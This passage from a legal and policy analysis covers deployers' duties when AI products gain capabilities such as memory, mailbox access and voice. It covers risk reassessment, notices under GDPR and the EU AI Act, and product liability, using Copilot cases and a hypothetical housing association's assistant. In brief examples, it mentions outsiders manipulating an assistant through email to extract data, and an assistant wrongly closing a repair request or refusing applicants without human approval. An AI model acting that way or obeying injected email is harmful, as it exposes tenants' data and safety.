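California's privacy regulator has set the clearest trigger for redoing a risk assessment. Under its regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, a business covered by the state's privacy law must update an assessment within 45 days of a material change and review it at least once every three years. The business must do the original assessment before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information, or lets automated technology replace human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or lending.

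A change is material if it creates a new negative impact, makes a known one larger or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. This definition suits capability expansions because it depends on how a change affects people, however small the change looks in the product. A change to one setting that removes an approval step would probably qualify.

The 45 days start when the change occurs, so a business that notices a default-on function six weeks later has only three days left. A business has until the end of 2027 to complete its first assessment of activities that began before 2026 and are continuing, so some Californian deployers have no assessment to update yet.

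Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers of high-risk AI to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, drops the impact assessments and relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge adverse ones.

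Colorado's separate privacy rules still require a controller to update its data protection assessment when a change to its processing materially alters the risk, as they have since 2023. The rules give a change of software or algorithm as possible examples. Controllers must also review assessments of certain kinds of profiling every year.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that includes a schedule for reassessment. After deployment, the agency must also monitor the system for changes. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

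| Rule | Who must act | Event | Deadline | Penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 35(11) | Controllers with a data protection impact assessment | The risk changes | None for a review; new high-risk processing needs an assessment before it starts | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover (UK: £8.7 million or 2%) | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 27(2) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers, if they use a high-risk system | The deployer considers part of its assessment out of date | None | Mostly left to national law | From 2 December 2027 |
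| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | All deployers of high-risk systems | Monitoring reveals a risk or a serious incident | Without undue delay for a risk; immediately for a serious incident | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's risk assessment regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy law that carry out listed activities | A material change | 45 days, plus a review every three years | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | Yes, with until the end of 2027 for older activities |
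| Colorado's privacy rules | Controllers under the state's privacy law | A change that materially alters the risk | No fixed period; yearly for some profiling | Up to $20,000 per violation | Yes |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Deployers of high-risk AI | An intentional and substantial modification | 90 days, plus a yearly assessment | Up to $20,000 per violation | No, replaced before it took effect |
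| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | The agency's own schedule, or changes it finds while monitoring | Set by the agency | No fine; the agency must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver | Yes |

Fines are a weak incentive for many public deployers because the GDPR and the AI Act let each EU country decide how far authorities can fine public bodies.

### Three assessments of Copilot in the Netherlands

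SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutions. In December 2024 it published a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, prepared with the consultancy Privacy Company. The assessment found four high risks. SURF told its members not to use the product for now, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

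SLM Rijk, the Dutch government's office for managing its large software suppliers, reached a similar conclusion the same week in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024). It also paused a separate study of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights because this type of AI needed additional evaluation methods.

SURF published an update on 11 September 2025, after negotiations in which Microsoft took or promised measures against all four risks. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium risks, both from those four, and nine low ones. One medium risk was that Copilot's replies could contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data. The other was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised usage data for 18 months.

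SURF's advice changed from "do not use" to limited use with precautions. The low ratings held only if an institution took the recommended steps, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing and writing a clear policy for staff. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of any complaints about inaccurate personal data. It planned to review the risks again after six months, and warned that the medium risks could become high if Microsoft did too little.

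The next reassessment came in May 2026, about eight months later. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reported that the advice was unchanged and the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft was still keeping the diagnostic data for up to 18 months.

These are serious assessments, and the first one gave Microsoft a strong reason to change its product. But the ratings changed because Microsoft dealt with risks the assessors had already found, which is different from checking the product's new capabilities. Microsoft's May summary does not mention Claude, although some European customers already had it on by default. The May reassessment also could not have tested the default switch due in December. A Dutch college that relies on the reassessment still has to decide about Claude for itself.

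Denmark's central government revised its own assessment faster. The title page of *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, 2026) dates the first version to 1 December 2025. The second version, which is 245 pages long and has updated content and annexes, is dated twelve weeks later, 23 February 2026.

### NTNU's pause over Outlook

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested Copilot in a "sandbox", a programme in which Norway's data protection authority advises an organisation on a new technology. NTNU published eight conclusions in early summer 2024, including that a public body needs an exit strategy, according to DataEthics.eu's *Norwegian Report*.

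In the project's final report that November, the authority, Datatilsynet (2024), warned that it might need to adjust its reports because technology and law were still developing. It told readers to follow the website version if the PDF differed. Few deployers put such a warning on their own assessments, although it would apply equally to those assessments.

NTNU later faced a change of this kind. Its IT director approved a revised security and privacy assessment of Copilot on 30 October 2025. Microsoft then began to expand what Copilot Chat could do in Outlook. From 19 March 2026, NTNU blocked Copilot Chat for employees in Outlook, on the web and in the mobile app until it had completed new assessments. Employees could still use it in Teams, as NTNU's *Copilot* page explains.

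This is close to what the GDPR requires. NTNU noticed the expansion, kept the part it had already assessed and gave itself time to examine the rest. But the block had a gap. NTNU treated anyone who was both a student and an employee as a student, and students kept their access in the browser, so an employee taking a course could apparently keep using a version that was blocked for other employees.

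Copilot's memory, by contrast, stayed on by default at NTNU, and the university advised staff to consider whether they needed it for work and to avoid asking Copilot to remember personal information. The October assessment may have covered memory. If it did not, the experiments described earlier suggest that the case for reviewing it was almost as strong as the case for reviewing Outlook.

### The European Parliament's switched-off features

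In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled AI features built into the tablets and smartphones it issues to members and staff. The disabled features included writing assistants, text and web page summaries, and virtual assistants, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Email, calendars and other everyday apps stayed on. The Parliament did not disclose the makes of the affected devices.

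The European Parliament disabled the AI features partly because they kept changing. According to an internal email quoted in POLITICO's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, some of them sent data to the cloud for tasks a device could do itself. The IT department was still working out how much data the suppliers received as the features evolved and reached more devices, and considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew.

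That decision was sensible because the organisation could not yet describe what it would be assessing. It did not stop people from using AI, because public chatbots were still available. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the Parliament's staff, were using AI every day. Committee chairs complained of a surge in amendments, some citing laws that did not exist.

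The Parliament was by then testing its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and hoped to introduce it as early as September. A deployer can block a function quickly, but if people want that function, the deployer should expect them to look for a substitute, and an unapproved chatbot may be riskier than the function it replaced.

### A housing association's assistant gains three functions

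Suppose the housing association with the repairs assistant is in an EU country. In March it writes a data protection impact assessment with six main lines. The software firm adds memory in June, access to the association's mailbox in September and telephone calls in November. The table shows what happens to each line if the association switches on all three.

| Line in the March assessment | After memory | After mailbox access | After voice |
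|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants send typed messages about repairs | True | False: it also reads email on any subject | False: it also receives speech and background sound |
| It keeps nothing between conversations | False | False | False |
| It reads only the current message and the repairs guide | False: it also reads stored notes | False: it also reads old email | False |
| It cannot send messages or change records | True | False | False |
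| It affects tenants who choose to write in | Mostly true, though it may store remarks about relatives | False: it also affects anyone who has emailed the association | False: it also affects anyone within earshot of a call |
| It labelled 200 typed test messages correctly | Doubtful, because answers can depend on earlier conversations | Doubtful for email | False as a guide to spoken requests |

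Adding **memory** makes two lines of the existing risk assessment clearly false. The GDPR applies immediately because the association now keeps personal data for longer and for a new purpose. That data may include illnesses or debts that tenants mentioned. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply even if they were in force, because the assistant still only handles repairs.

The association should restrict what the assistant can store about tenants. Storing a boiler model and the best time to visit would help tenants, so the association could allow those two facts, delete them after a year and exclude everything else. Staff should then tell the assistant about a made-up illness to check that it is not stored, and confirm that anything they delete is gone. If the software firm cannot offer these limits, the association should leave the memory function off.

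**Mailbox access** undermines the assessment most. With it, the assistant meets all three conditions described earlier that can let an outsider extract information. The mailbox may also contain more than its owner remembers. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from the information security service for Dutch municipalities, warns that organisations often fail to restrict their files properly, and that Copilot can then reach documents it should not. The same problem applies to a shared mailbox holding ten years of complaints, medical letters and arrears notices.

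The GDPR requires a new assessment before this processing starts. If the association allocates homes on the council's behalf, the mailbox will contain applications, and an assistant that starts sorting applicants by need could also be high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that judge eligibility for essential public services on a public authority's behalf. If the assistant is high-risk, the association would probably need a fundamental rights impact assessment from December 2027, because it provides a public service.

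The association should block the connection. It could later consider a new address used only for repairs, with no old messages in it and a staff member approving everything the assistant sends. That would be a different and much safer function, with its own short assessment.

**Voice** may be the easiest of the three changes to approve, although it looks the most dramatic. The association needs to reassess before launch because it will receive new data from new people. It should also get written confirmation that the assistant only transcribes calls and deletes the audio, because identifying callers by voice or scoring their emotions would trigger the stricter rules described earlier.

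Combining voice with memory creates the harder problem. Tenants log in before they type, but anyone can ring up and give a neighbour's address. A violent former partner could call, claim to be the tenant and ask when the repair visit is. The association should stop the assistant from using memory on telephone calls until callers can prove who they are. It should also test how the assistant handles spoken reports of emergencies, including ones from people with strong accents on bad lines. If the assistant passes, the association can accept voice calls and keep a human line open.

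In October the firm also replaces the underlying model with a newer one that has the same functions and permissions. The assistant passes the same 200 tests as before, so the association records the date and accepts the change without revising the rest of the assessment.

In the UK, the association would reach the same results under data protection law, but the AI Act would not normally apply.

### Can anyone afford to keep reassessing?

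A housing association might reasonably object that it cannot do all this every time a supplier changes something. SURF's 2025 update ran to 217 pages, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. National bodies with specialist staff produced both that update and the Danish assessment. SLBdiensten's *Onderzoek security- en governanceoplossingen en AI* (2026), a survey of Dutch schools, found that capacity and complexity were bigger obstacles than the technology. If schools and housing associations had to reassess every week, they would soon be updating little more than the document's date.

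Updating an assessment takes much less work than writing one. Jose Lugo's *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026) puts the update for Microsoft's new supplier at between half a day and a day. Lugo is a consultant who sells such reviews, and a new supplier is simpler to assess than a mailbox connection. But even if a mailbox connection took three days, a deployer could manage that once or twice a year.

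The time required therefore depends mainly on how many changes get a full update. If a supplier makes 300 changes a year, updating the assessment for all of them at half a day each would take 150 working days. If someone instead spends five minutes sorting each change, and ten of them need a full day each, the total is about 13 days.

To sort changes quickly, the deployer can ask whether each one lets the product receive new data or data about new people, keep anything for longer, reach a new source, or act with less approval. If a change does none of these, a dated line in a log is enough. The person sorting should compare each change with the functions already switched on, since a connector that looks harmless may be dangerous in combination with them. Sorting still depends on the supplier describing its changes honestly, and it will miss changes the supplier does not announce, so the deployer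 also needs the simple tests described earlier.

A deployer can save more time by approving some changes in advance, much as the FDA does with a medical device manufacturer's change plan. The housing association might accept any new model that passes its 200 tests, and any new connection to a document that is already public. Advance approval works well for changes the association can describe precisely, but badly for functions nobody has imagined yet. A limit as loose as "other productivity features" would be a blanket approval. Advance approval satisfies the GDPR only if the association examined the risks of what it approved.

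Periodic review catches what the other methods miss, including the combined effect of many small changes. Schnurr proposes such checks as a backstop for providers, and they suit deployers too. Vestland fylkeskommune (2025), a Norwegian county, includes deciding how often to update the assessment, and who is responsible, in its Copilot checklist. But periodic review alone is too slow. If an organisation reviews every six months and changes arrive at random, a risky function will run for three months on average before anyone examines it.

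Organisations can also share the work of assessment. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* gives health and care organisations a text to adapt, and Datatilsynet's *Skriftlig innspill til Malthe Sorenssen utvalget* suggests coordinating assessments across Norwegian universities. One expert team can study a product far better than many hospitals working separately. But much of the risk comes from local use, which a shared document doesn't describe. NHS England notes that the risk varies with use and that an organisation may want separate assessments for particular uses.

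The sorting questions seem the best place for a small deployer to start, with a review every six months as a backup and advance approval for routine model changes. The objection applies most strongly to a duty to rewrite the full assessment for every update, which none of these laws imposes.

The worry about formality is harder to answer. Long documents make it worse, because nobody can quickly check whether 245 pages are still accurate. A line such as "keeps nothing between conversations" is easier to keep accurate, since anyone can test it in five minutes.

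Reassessment also becomes a formality if the organisation cannot act on a bad result. A council that runs entirely on one supplier's software will be tempted to find every new risk acceptable. This is a good reason to have an exit strategy. NTNU recommended one in 2024, and *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser*, from the Danish government's IT agency, Statens It, also recommends one. The strategy need not involve replacing the whole product. For the repairs assistant, it might be a phone number, an email address and two members of staff who still know how to book a plumber without it.

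## What must users, workers and affected people be told?

A deployer that has updated its risk assessment may also have to correct what it has told people. A new capability can make a notice false, as when a chatbot that "keeps nothing between conversations" gains memory. More often, it makes the notice incomplete. If the housing association tells tenants that they are writing to a machine, that notice is still true after the machine gains access to ten years of their emails, but it omits this access, which most tenants would want to know about.

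A vague notice such as "We may use AI to improve our services" stays true after any update, but only because it tells tenants almost nothing.

### Who owes what under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places two duties on providers and two on deployers. The table shows which new features can trigger them, based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

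| New feature | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sends its own replies, in writing or speech | Make sure people learn that they are dealing with AI | None |
| Generates or alters text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Label deep fakes, and some text on matters of public interest |
| Infers emotions, or sorts people into groups such as age bands, from faces or voices | None | Tell everyone exposed to it |
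| Remembers earlier conversations | None | None |

A chatbot that identified itself as a machine in March does not generally need a new Article 50 notice when it starts to remember tenants, because Article 50 is about whether people know that AI is involved and requires little disclosure of what the AI can do. The Commission does expect periodic reminders where people may become emotionally dependent on a system, and memory could make such dependence more likely. For an ordinary repairs assistant, though, the duty to tell tenants about memory comes mainly from data protection law.

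The Commission's transparency guidelines are not binding. *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their formal adoption until every translation was ready. The translations were on the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) by 5 November.

The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market does not extend to Article 50. Providers of existing systems got extra time to add machine-readable marks, but that period ended on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

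### When an assistant starts to contact people itself

Removing a human approval step can create a new duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. If an assistant drafts a letter and a member of staff checks and sends it, the assistant is not dealing directly with the recipient. Once the assistant can send the letter itself, the provider must make sure the recipient learns that the letter comes from AI. According to the European Commission, this duty applies even if a person could have stepped in.

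The repairs assistant may also email someone the deployer had not thought of as a user, such as a plumber, who is then dealing with AI as well. Under the guidelines, an AI agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Providers cannot predict everyone an agent will contact, so they should build in this disclosure wherever the agent is reasonably likely to contact a person.

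Voice interactions need their own notice because callers cannot see a label above a message box. The Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start of the call and does not consider a distinctive tone enough. It also rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, and labels such as "assistant" that do not make clear that the person is dealing with an AI system.

Providers can omit the notice if the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. In its view, the exception covers an internal assistant for trained staff who know what they are using, but not a chatbot open to the general public, whose users may include children and people who know little about AI. An organisation that opens its internal assistant to customers can no longer rely on the exception.

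These duties fall on the provider, but a deployer can undermine the notice by giving its chatbot a human name and photograph. The deployer should check that the notice still appears whenever the product gains a new channel. Consumer law may require more. For example, a company that sells a coaching subscription may have to tell customers before they sign up that the coach is a chatbot, even if they could have guessed.

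### Features that give the deployer a duty of its own

Suppose the repairs line starts to estimate from callers' voices how upset they are. The high-risk rules for this will not apply until December 2027, but Article 50 already requires the housing association to tell callers, by the time the analysis starts, that it is using emotion recognition. Telling people does not make the system lawful, and the Act bans most such systems when they are used on the deployer's own workers.

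The same duty covers biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups using biometric data. If a museum's cameras gain a function that estimates visitors' ages, the museum could put a clear sign at each entrance to the room. Article 50 requires the sign to disclose only that the system is operating. The GDPR also requires the museum to give its reasons and other details. The European Commission notes that deployers can sometimes combine the two notices.

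A deployer that uses image, voice or video generators may have to label deep fakes. The Act's definition is wider than the everyday one because it covers realistic depictions of objects and places as well as people, and the Commission includes things that do not exist but plausibly could. Content can count as a deep fake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results, so an internal video can count.

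For the housing association, the risk is more likely to come from a picture of a flat. If staff use a new image generator to show an unbuilt kitchen refurbishment and the result looks like a photograph, the association should label it. An obvious cartoon of the same kitchen would not need a label. The provider's hidden marks are not enough, because tenants cannot see them. Films, satire and other evidently creative works can carry a less intrusive label.

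The rule on text is narrower. A deployer must label AI-generated or altered text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as a summary of a town council's decision. Internal messages and a chatbot's answer to one person do not count as published. The deployer can also omit the label if someone has reviewed the text, including its facts and not only its spelling, and a named person, office or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

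A new function can remove this exception after the reviewer has finished. Suppose a council official approves a web page about flood warnings, and the publishing software then gains a tool that automatically rewrites approved pages in simpler language. Under the guidelines, any substantive change by AI after approval brings back the duty to label, so the council would need to review the simplified version or label it.

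A company cannot easily avoid these duties by saying that the supplier switched the function on. The Commission treats an organisation as the deployer if it decides how and for what purposes to use a system, even without technical control over it. Employees acting under its instructions are not separate deployers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A small company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000.

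### Workers and people subject to high-risk decisions

The AI Act requires two further notices for high-risk systems. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses such a system in the workplace. Under Article 26(11), deployers of systems with a purpose listed in Annex III must inform people if the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A retailer with a hiring tool would have to tell applicants, and also its staff if it used the tool for promotions.

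Both duties belong to the postponed high-risk rules, so neither applies before December 2027.

These notices are weak protection against later changes. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but not what the system analyses. If the retailer's tool gained video analysis, a notice saying "we use an AI system to help choose candidates" would still be true. The retailer would have to issue a new notice if the change legally made the tool a new system, but arguably not otherwise. The GDPR is more useful because it requires the retailer to explain why it is collecting the videos when it collects them.

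National employment law can also require more than a notice. In Germany, a works council must generally agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Four weeks' warning of a default-on function may be too short to reach an agreement, in which case the employer would have to keep the function off.

The GDPR already requires an organisation to tell people if it makes significant decisions about them solely by automated means, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. In the earlier example, an assistant asked to clear a backlog of email refused 30 job applicants. The company had told the applicants nothing because it had never planned to automate the decision, but the duty applies even without such a plan.

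### Telling people before memory starts

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell people why it is collecting their data and how long it will keep the data. If the controller later wants to use the data for another purpose, Article 13(3) requires it to tell those people first. The UK GDPR has essentially the same rule.

When the repairs assistant gains memory in June, tenants who write after the change need a correct notice by the time they write. The association must also tell tenants who wrote earlier, such as those who wrote in March to get a tap mended, before the assistant searches their messages for facts to remember. The easiest way to avoid the need for this second notice is to start with an empty memory.

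The association could plausibly argue that remembering the model of a tenant's boiler serves the same purpose as before, since it still helps with repairs. The argument is much weaker for a remark about debts. Even if the purpose were the same in both cases, the association would have to correct its old statement about how long it keeps data, which would now be wrong. A notice alone also does not make every new purpose lawful. The new purpose must be compatible with the original one, unless the association has consent or a law permits the change.

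The chatbot's memory may also store facts about people who have never used it, such as a tenant's sick father. Article 14 generally requires the association to inform him too, usually within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It is simpler and kinder not to store remarks about relatives.

An email or a message in the chatbot would be a better way to announce this than silently replacing the privacy policy on a website. The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 transparency guidelines that it is unfair to expect people to keep checking a policy for changes. The association has to send the notice before the supplier's default takes effect, which leaves a few weeks at most with the suppliers described earlier.

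### Quietly changed terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal rule that requires notice when a product gains a capability. The main federal constraint is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, published a warning titled *AI (and other) Companies*.

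The warning concerned companies that want their users' data for AI but have promised to protect it. The FTC wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing data or training AI on it and to tell consumers only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms. The staff cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. The FTC had alleged that, without telling customers or getting their consent, the company changed its privacy policy so that it could share their data. The agency made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company in 2023.

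The same reasoning could apply to memory. Suppose a Californian property company promises tenants that its chatbot deletes every conversation, and the supplier then switches on memory. The company has broken its promise even though it changed nothing itself, and the FTC does not have to prove that it meant to deceive. Announcing in advance that the chatbot will remember future conversations is much safer than applying memory to those collected under the old promise. A company that never made such a promise faces less risk under Section 5.

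The FTC's approach to AI has changed since then. It has removed at least three posts about AI from that period, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. In December 2025 it also set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the question in that case was whether the FTC could restrict a service because users might misuse it.

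The FTC still enforces privacy promises. In March 2026 it settled with Match Group and the company behind the dating site OkCupid over an allegation that OkCupid gave about three million users' photographs to an AI company in 2014 without notice or a chance to opt out. The settlement prohibits further misrepresentations but carries no fine. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, considers it a traditional deception case. It concerned a broken promise, whereas the 2024 warning was about rewriting the promise, and the FTC does not appear to have brought an AI case over a rewritten promise since. For now, an American deployer probably faces more risk from making a false statement about its chatbot than from the chatbot's new abilities.

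### When the same case gets a different answer

Most of these rules don't cover updates that change the product's answers but leave every notice accurate. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity: a user gives the system the same input as before, gets a different output, and cannot tell why. This is a particular problem for professionals because they learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading.

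Their main example is an imaginary system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans, the patient's age and other details to recommend treatment on the spot, transfer to a specialist centre, or monitoring. After eight months, a firmware upgrade alters the hospitals' scanners, so the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and more borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer. The update stays within the limits of the conformity assessment, so the provider does not need a new assessment.

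To decide whether to tell doctors about the update, the provider measures each item in the system's trustworthiness profile, which Ferrario also uses to judge whether a system is still the same. The provider then divides the possible results into trustworthiness levels. In the simplest example, accuracy is the only measure, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9 separate three levels. A fall from 0.95 to 0.92 leaves the system in the top level, but a fall to 0.89 moves it to the middle level and may require the provider to correct the system, restore the old version or have it reassessed.

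The last step is for updates that do not change the level. The provider calculates the distance Δ between the latest measurements and those at deployment, t₀, and compares it with a threshold ε:

If Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε, tell users about the update.

The simplest distance adds up the sizes of the changes. Suppose the provider measures accuracy, which rises from 0.92 to 0.93, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer, which rises from 0.30 to 0.41. The distance is 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.12. If the threshold is 0.10, the provider must tell the doctors, even though accuracy has improved and the system is still in the top level.

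Comparing each version with the one at deployment also catches gradual change. If three updates each moved the system by 0.04 in the same direction, the third would trigger a notice, whereas comparing each version with the previous one would never trigger one. But every small update after that would trigger another notice, unless the provider resets the starting point once users know about the change.

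Ferrario and Hatherley want the notice to appear where doctors work, because a doctor treating a stroke won't read a changelog. Their sample banner includes the date of the update and a warning that "transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". One tap opens a short comparison. Managers get a fuller summary, and auditors get the complete record.

They also want doctors or hospitals to acknowledge the notice. In their example, a junior doctor relies on the system four days after the update, and a patient who needed a transfer gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. An acknowledgement would fill that gap in the record. It could also shift blame onto a tired doctor who tapped "OK", so a hospital should not treat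 the tap as proof that the doctor understood the change.

The method depends heavily on what the provider chooses to measure. If the profile in the invented example had included only accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and the doctors would have received no notice. The provider also sets the threshold, and may prefer a high one if notices worry customers. Ferrario and Hatherley say the provider should document the choice so that others can review it. They have not tested the framework in a hospital.

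Measuring the distance between scores before and after an update is less suitable for capability expansions. Adding memory could leave every existing score unchanged, so the distance would be zero even though the system had started to store patients' details. For a new capability, it is better to ask whether people would do anything differently if they knew about it. A tenant who learns that the chatbot now has a memory may decide not to mention her debts, but she would probably do nothing differently if she learned that it can now read a public guide to boilers.

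### Do people read notices?

People mostly ignore long legal notices. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software companies and found that one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service under which their data would be shared with employers and they would have to give up their first-born child.

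Short warnings at the right moment can do better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users ignored about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious sites and a tenth of Firefox's. But they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, so good timing does not guarantee that people will act on a warning.

Hospitals have the same problem. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Some of those decisions were probably correct, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. But a banner in a stroke system would be one of many alerts that doctors see, which supports Ferrario and Hatherley's case for a threshold.

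Saying nothing also has drawbacks. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, found that an update that makes an AI system more accurate can still make people and the system perform worse together if it introduces errors in cases where users had learned to trust the system. This is good evidence that misplaced reliance is a problem, but it does not show that notifying users would fix it.

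None of this research tested a notice about a chatbot's new capability, and Article 50 is only four months old. The closest evidence suggests that deployers should send few notices, keep them short and show them just before people do something the change affects. Deployers need not announce every new model version to tenants, because too many notices would overload them, but they should tell tenants when a product gains memory or emotion recognition, since these changes are rare and people may well act on the news. Staff who rely on the product's judgements need to hear about more updates than tenants do.

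### Rewriting a notice when a chatbot gains memory

In March, the housing association puts this above the message box:

> You are writing to an AI system, not a person. It uses your message to answer your question about repairs. It keeps nothing between conversations.

In June it allows the assistant to remember two facts, and replaces the notice before memory starts:

> You are writing to an AI system, not a person.
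>
> From 15 June, it remembers your boiler model and the best time to visit, so that you don't have to repeat them. It carries nothing else from one conversation to the next. We delete both facts after a year.
>
> You can see or delete them, or turn memory off, under "What it remembers". You can speak to a person by calling the repairs line.

Each tenant should see the new version before typing their first message after the change. Tenants would not learn from "We have updated our privacy policy" that the chatbot now has a memory. A link can lead to the full privacy notice, with the legal basis, the name of the software firm and tenants' rights.

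The new notice is true only if the delete function and the limits on memory work, so the association should finish the memory checks described earlier before it publishes the notice. When the assistant starts taking calls in November, callers will need a spoken notice, which can be shorter because memory stays off on the phone.

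## Who answers for harm from a capability the deployer did not request?

A new function can harm someone even if the deployer has updated its risk assessment and told everyone about the change. Who pays depends on the kind of harm, the country and the contract. Under new EU rules, the company that supplied a defective update will usually have to compensate someone who is physically injured. For most other harms, the deployer is more likely to have to pay, because people can often sue it for its own carelessness and its contract may stop it from recovering much from the supplier.

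### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product however the customer receives it, including as an online service, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

Suppose the housing association's software firm releases an update that, by default, lets the repairs assistant close requests without staff approval. The assistant mistakes a tenant's report of a faulty boiler for a duplicate and closes it. Carbon monoxide from the boiler then leaves her with lasting injuries. She could claim compensation from the firm without proving that it was careless, but she would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injuries.

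A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider the effect of any ability to "acquire new features" after supply. A warning in the release notes would not make an otherwise defective function safe.

The firm might argue that it supplied only information, which the Directive does not count as a product. That argument is weak here because the assistant closed the request itself. It would be somewhat stronger if the assistant had only told the tenant that her boiler was safe. But the Directive gives e-books and media files as examples of information, and lists AI systems among products.

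The tenant may not know that the assistant changed. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its change log and test results. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the tenant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity. The firm can try to rebut these presumptions.

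### Updates under the vendor's control

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they supplied the product. The Directive removes this defence for software, updates and substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the vendor of a hosted assistant has control while it can still change the assistant.

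The firm also cannot reduce what it owes the tenant by arguing that the association should have turned the function off, because another party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The same applies if an outsider manipulates a defective assistant by emailing it. After paying, the firm may be able to recover part of the money from the association under national law.

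Refusing every update is also risky for deployers. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, but not if it supplied the update and the product's owner failed to install it. If a vendor bundles a security fix with a new mailbox connection, a deployer that rejects both may weaken its legal position. It should ask the vendor to supply the fix separately.

### When the deployer counts as the manufacturer

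An ordinary deployer is not liable under the Directive. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on the product, or if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

The Directive uses product safety law's test for a substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

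Turning on a function the vendor built should not make the deployer a manufacturer, because the vendor has authorised the change. Connecting outside tools is riskier for the deployer, because under the Directive a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. A deployer that uses an open connector to attach a program the vendor has never approved may therefore be responsible for any resulting harm.

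| What happened | Who is liable to the tenant under the Directive |
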